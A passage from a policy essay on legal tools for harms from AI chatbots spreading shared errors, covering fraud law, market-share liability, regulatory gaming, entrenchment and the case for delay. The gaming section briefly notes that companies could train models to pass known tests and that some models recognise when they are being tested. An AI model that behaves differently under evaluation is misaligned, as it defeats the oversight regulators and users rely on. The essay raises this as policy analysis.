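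Fraud law, which the Justice Department used against the cigarette companies, avoids this question by punishing a company only for claims about its own product that it knows are false. It could apply if a company advertised an assistant as reliable while its own tests showed that millions of users were getting the same false answer. It would not apply if the company admitted the error rate or had never measured it. On its own, fraud law therefore gives companies a reason not to measure their error rates, which is another argument for compulsory testing.

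### Liability by market share

Between the 1940s and 1971, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of their daughters later developed a rare vaginal cancer. The link was easy to establish because seven of the first eight young women studied with the cancer had been exposed before birth, compared with none of 32 without it. But about 200 companies had made the drug, and by the time the daughters fell ill, few families knew whose pills the mother had taken.

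In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES pills sold. Each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it had not made the pills her mother took. A company with 30 percent of the market would therefore pay about 30 percent of the damages in each case, and over many cases its total payments would roughly equal the harm it had caused.

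Market-share liability helps a plaintiff who knows that a product caused the injury but not which company made it. Chatbot users usually have the opposite problem, because they can find out which company's assistant they used but can't show that the assistant, and not a friend or a newspaper, gave them a false belief.

Some legal scholars have proposed proportional liability for harms whose individual victims can't be identified. Suppose 1,000 in every 100,000 people make a certain mistake with their medicine without using a chatbot, and 1,250 in every 100,000 do after using one. The mistake costs each of them $40,000. Among 100,000 users, the chatbot causes 250 extra mistakes, but the chance that it caused any particular user's mistake is only 20 percent (250 ÷ 1,250). A court that asks whether the chatbot probably caused the mistake will award nothing. Under proportional liability, each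 of the 1,250 users receives 20 percent of the loss, or $8,000, and the company pays $10 million, which equals the harm it caused. If several companies' models gave the same wrong answer, the court could divide that sum among them by market share.

Courts have rarely gone this far, because the rule pays 1,000 people whom the company did not harm and underpays the 250 it did. It also requires a good estimate of the extra mistakes and a loss in dollars, which are available for medicine errors but not for a gradual narrowing of opinion.

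### Gaming, power and entrenchment

Companies learn to satisfy whatever a regulator measures. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust only during the test. An AI company could train its model to give varied and accurate answers to a known set of questions without improving its other answers. Some models can already recognise when they are being tested. Fresh, secret questions would help, as would surveys of the public, whom a company cannot easily coach. Neither would remove the problem, because any short list of questions covers only a little of what people believe.

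A more serious danger is that a government that measures public error, deciding which errors count and tracking which groups hold them, could use the results against its opponents. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. So many critics compared it to a ministry of truth that the department paused it within three weeks and later closed it. Officials may also punish people who produce figures they dislike. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, and figures on public ignorance would be much easier to dispute than figures on employment.

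The risk would be lower if the body measured only groups, kept no record of individuals' answers, published its questions after use, and had no power to order anyone to change what they say. A legislature could also fund two rival measurers, such as universities with different political reputations. But a government determined to misuse the data could remove these protections, so countries with weak courts may be safer without the body.

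Rules on AI may also help the largest companies. A yearly audit that costs $2 million takes 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 percent fewer outside technology firms, the market for those firms' services became about 17 percent more concentrated, and Google gained market share. When the harm comes from many people getting the same errors from the same AI system, a rule that leaves fewer providers could make it worse.

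The usual answer is to exempt small companies, as California does from its heaviest duties. Agreements between companies carry a similar risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Its outcome may determine whether companies can cooperate on safety without a law that permits it.

### The case for doing nothing yet

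The evidence gives legislators some reason to wait. Eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed anyone's opinion, chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and nobody has shown that people who use AI share more errors than they did before. The products also change every few months. A rule written for the chatbots of 2026 may not suit any product people use in 2030, but companies and officials will have adapted to it by then. For example, American regulators kept discounting UHF television stations under national ownership limits for years after digital broadcasting had removed the reason for doing so.

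A simple calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year for ten years and would prevent a harm worth $30 billion a year, but there is only a one-in-five chance that the harm is real:

- Acting now costs $100 billion and prevents an expected $60 billion of harm, a loss of $40 billion.
- Doing nothing gains and loses nothing by comparison.
- Spending $2 billion on a two-year study, and adopting the rule only if the harm is real, gains an expected $30 billion. (There is a one-in-five chance of saving $20 billion a year for eight years, less the cost of the study.)

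In this example, the study is the best choice only because it settles the question and the harm can be stopped later. If shared errors weaken a society's ability to notice those errors, the harm may be harder to reverse than assumed here. Kolt would give such worst cases more weight than they get in an ordinary calculation.

Governments can also study a harm while they wait to regulate it. After 1926 the American government put off regulating leaded petrol without studying it, and the additive spread until its makers had far more to defend. The argument for restraint is strong against limits, taxes and caps based on guesses, but weak against surveys, published test results and a draft bill, which cost little and restrict nobody's speech.

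### Which tool removes which obstacle

| Tool | No event | No organised claimant | No proof in the single case | No agreed judge of truth | Main weakness for AI and belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the total | Yes, if the law sets review dates | Partly; citizens may have to sue | Yes | No | No known safe level |
| Scheduled reports | Yes | No | Partly, by collecting evidence | No | Governments can ignore them |
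| Law drafted in advance | Partly; it needs an event or a trigger | No | No | No | May pass in haste |
| Tax on the activity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it ignores content | No unit of false belief |
| Limit on market share | No | No | Yes | Yes | Rival models share errors |
| Public alternative | No | Partly; its audience may defend it | Yes | Mostly | Political control or cuts |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Companies can train for the test |
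| Outside audit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Auditors who depend on the company |
| Suit by a state | No | Yes | Partly | No | Still favours cases with named victims |
| Public nuisance | No | Yes, through the government | Yes | No | No recognised right to shared knowledge |
| Fraud law | No | Yes, through the government | Yes | Partly; internal documents show what the company knew | Rewards companies that never measure |
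| Liability by market share | No | No | Partly; it settles which company, not whether AI was the cause | No | Needs a loss in money |
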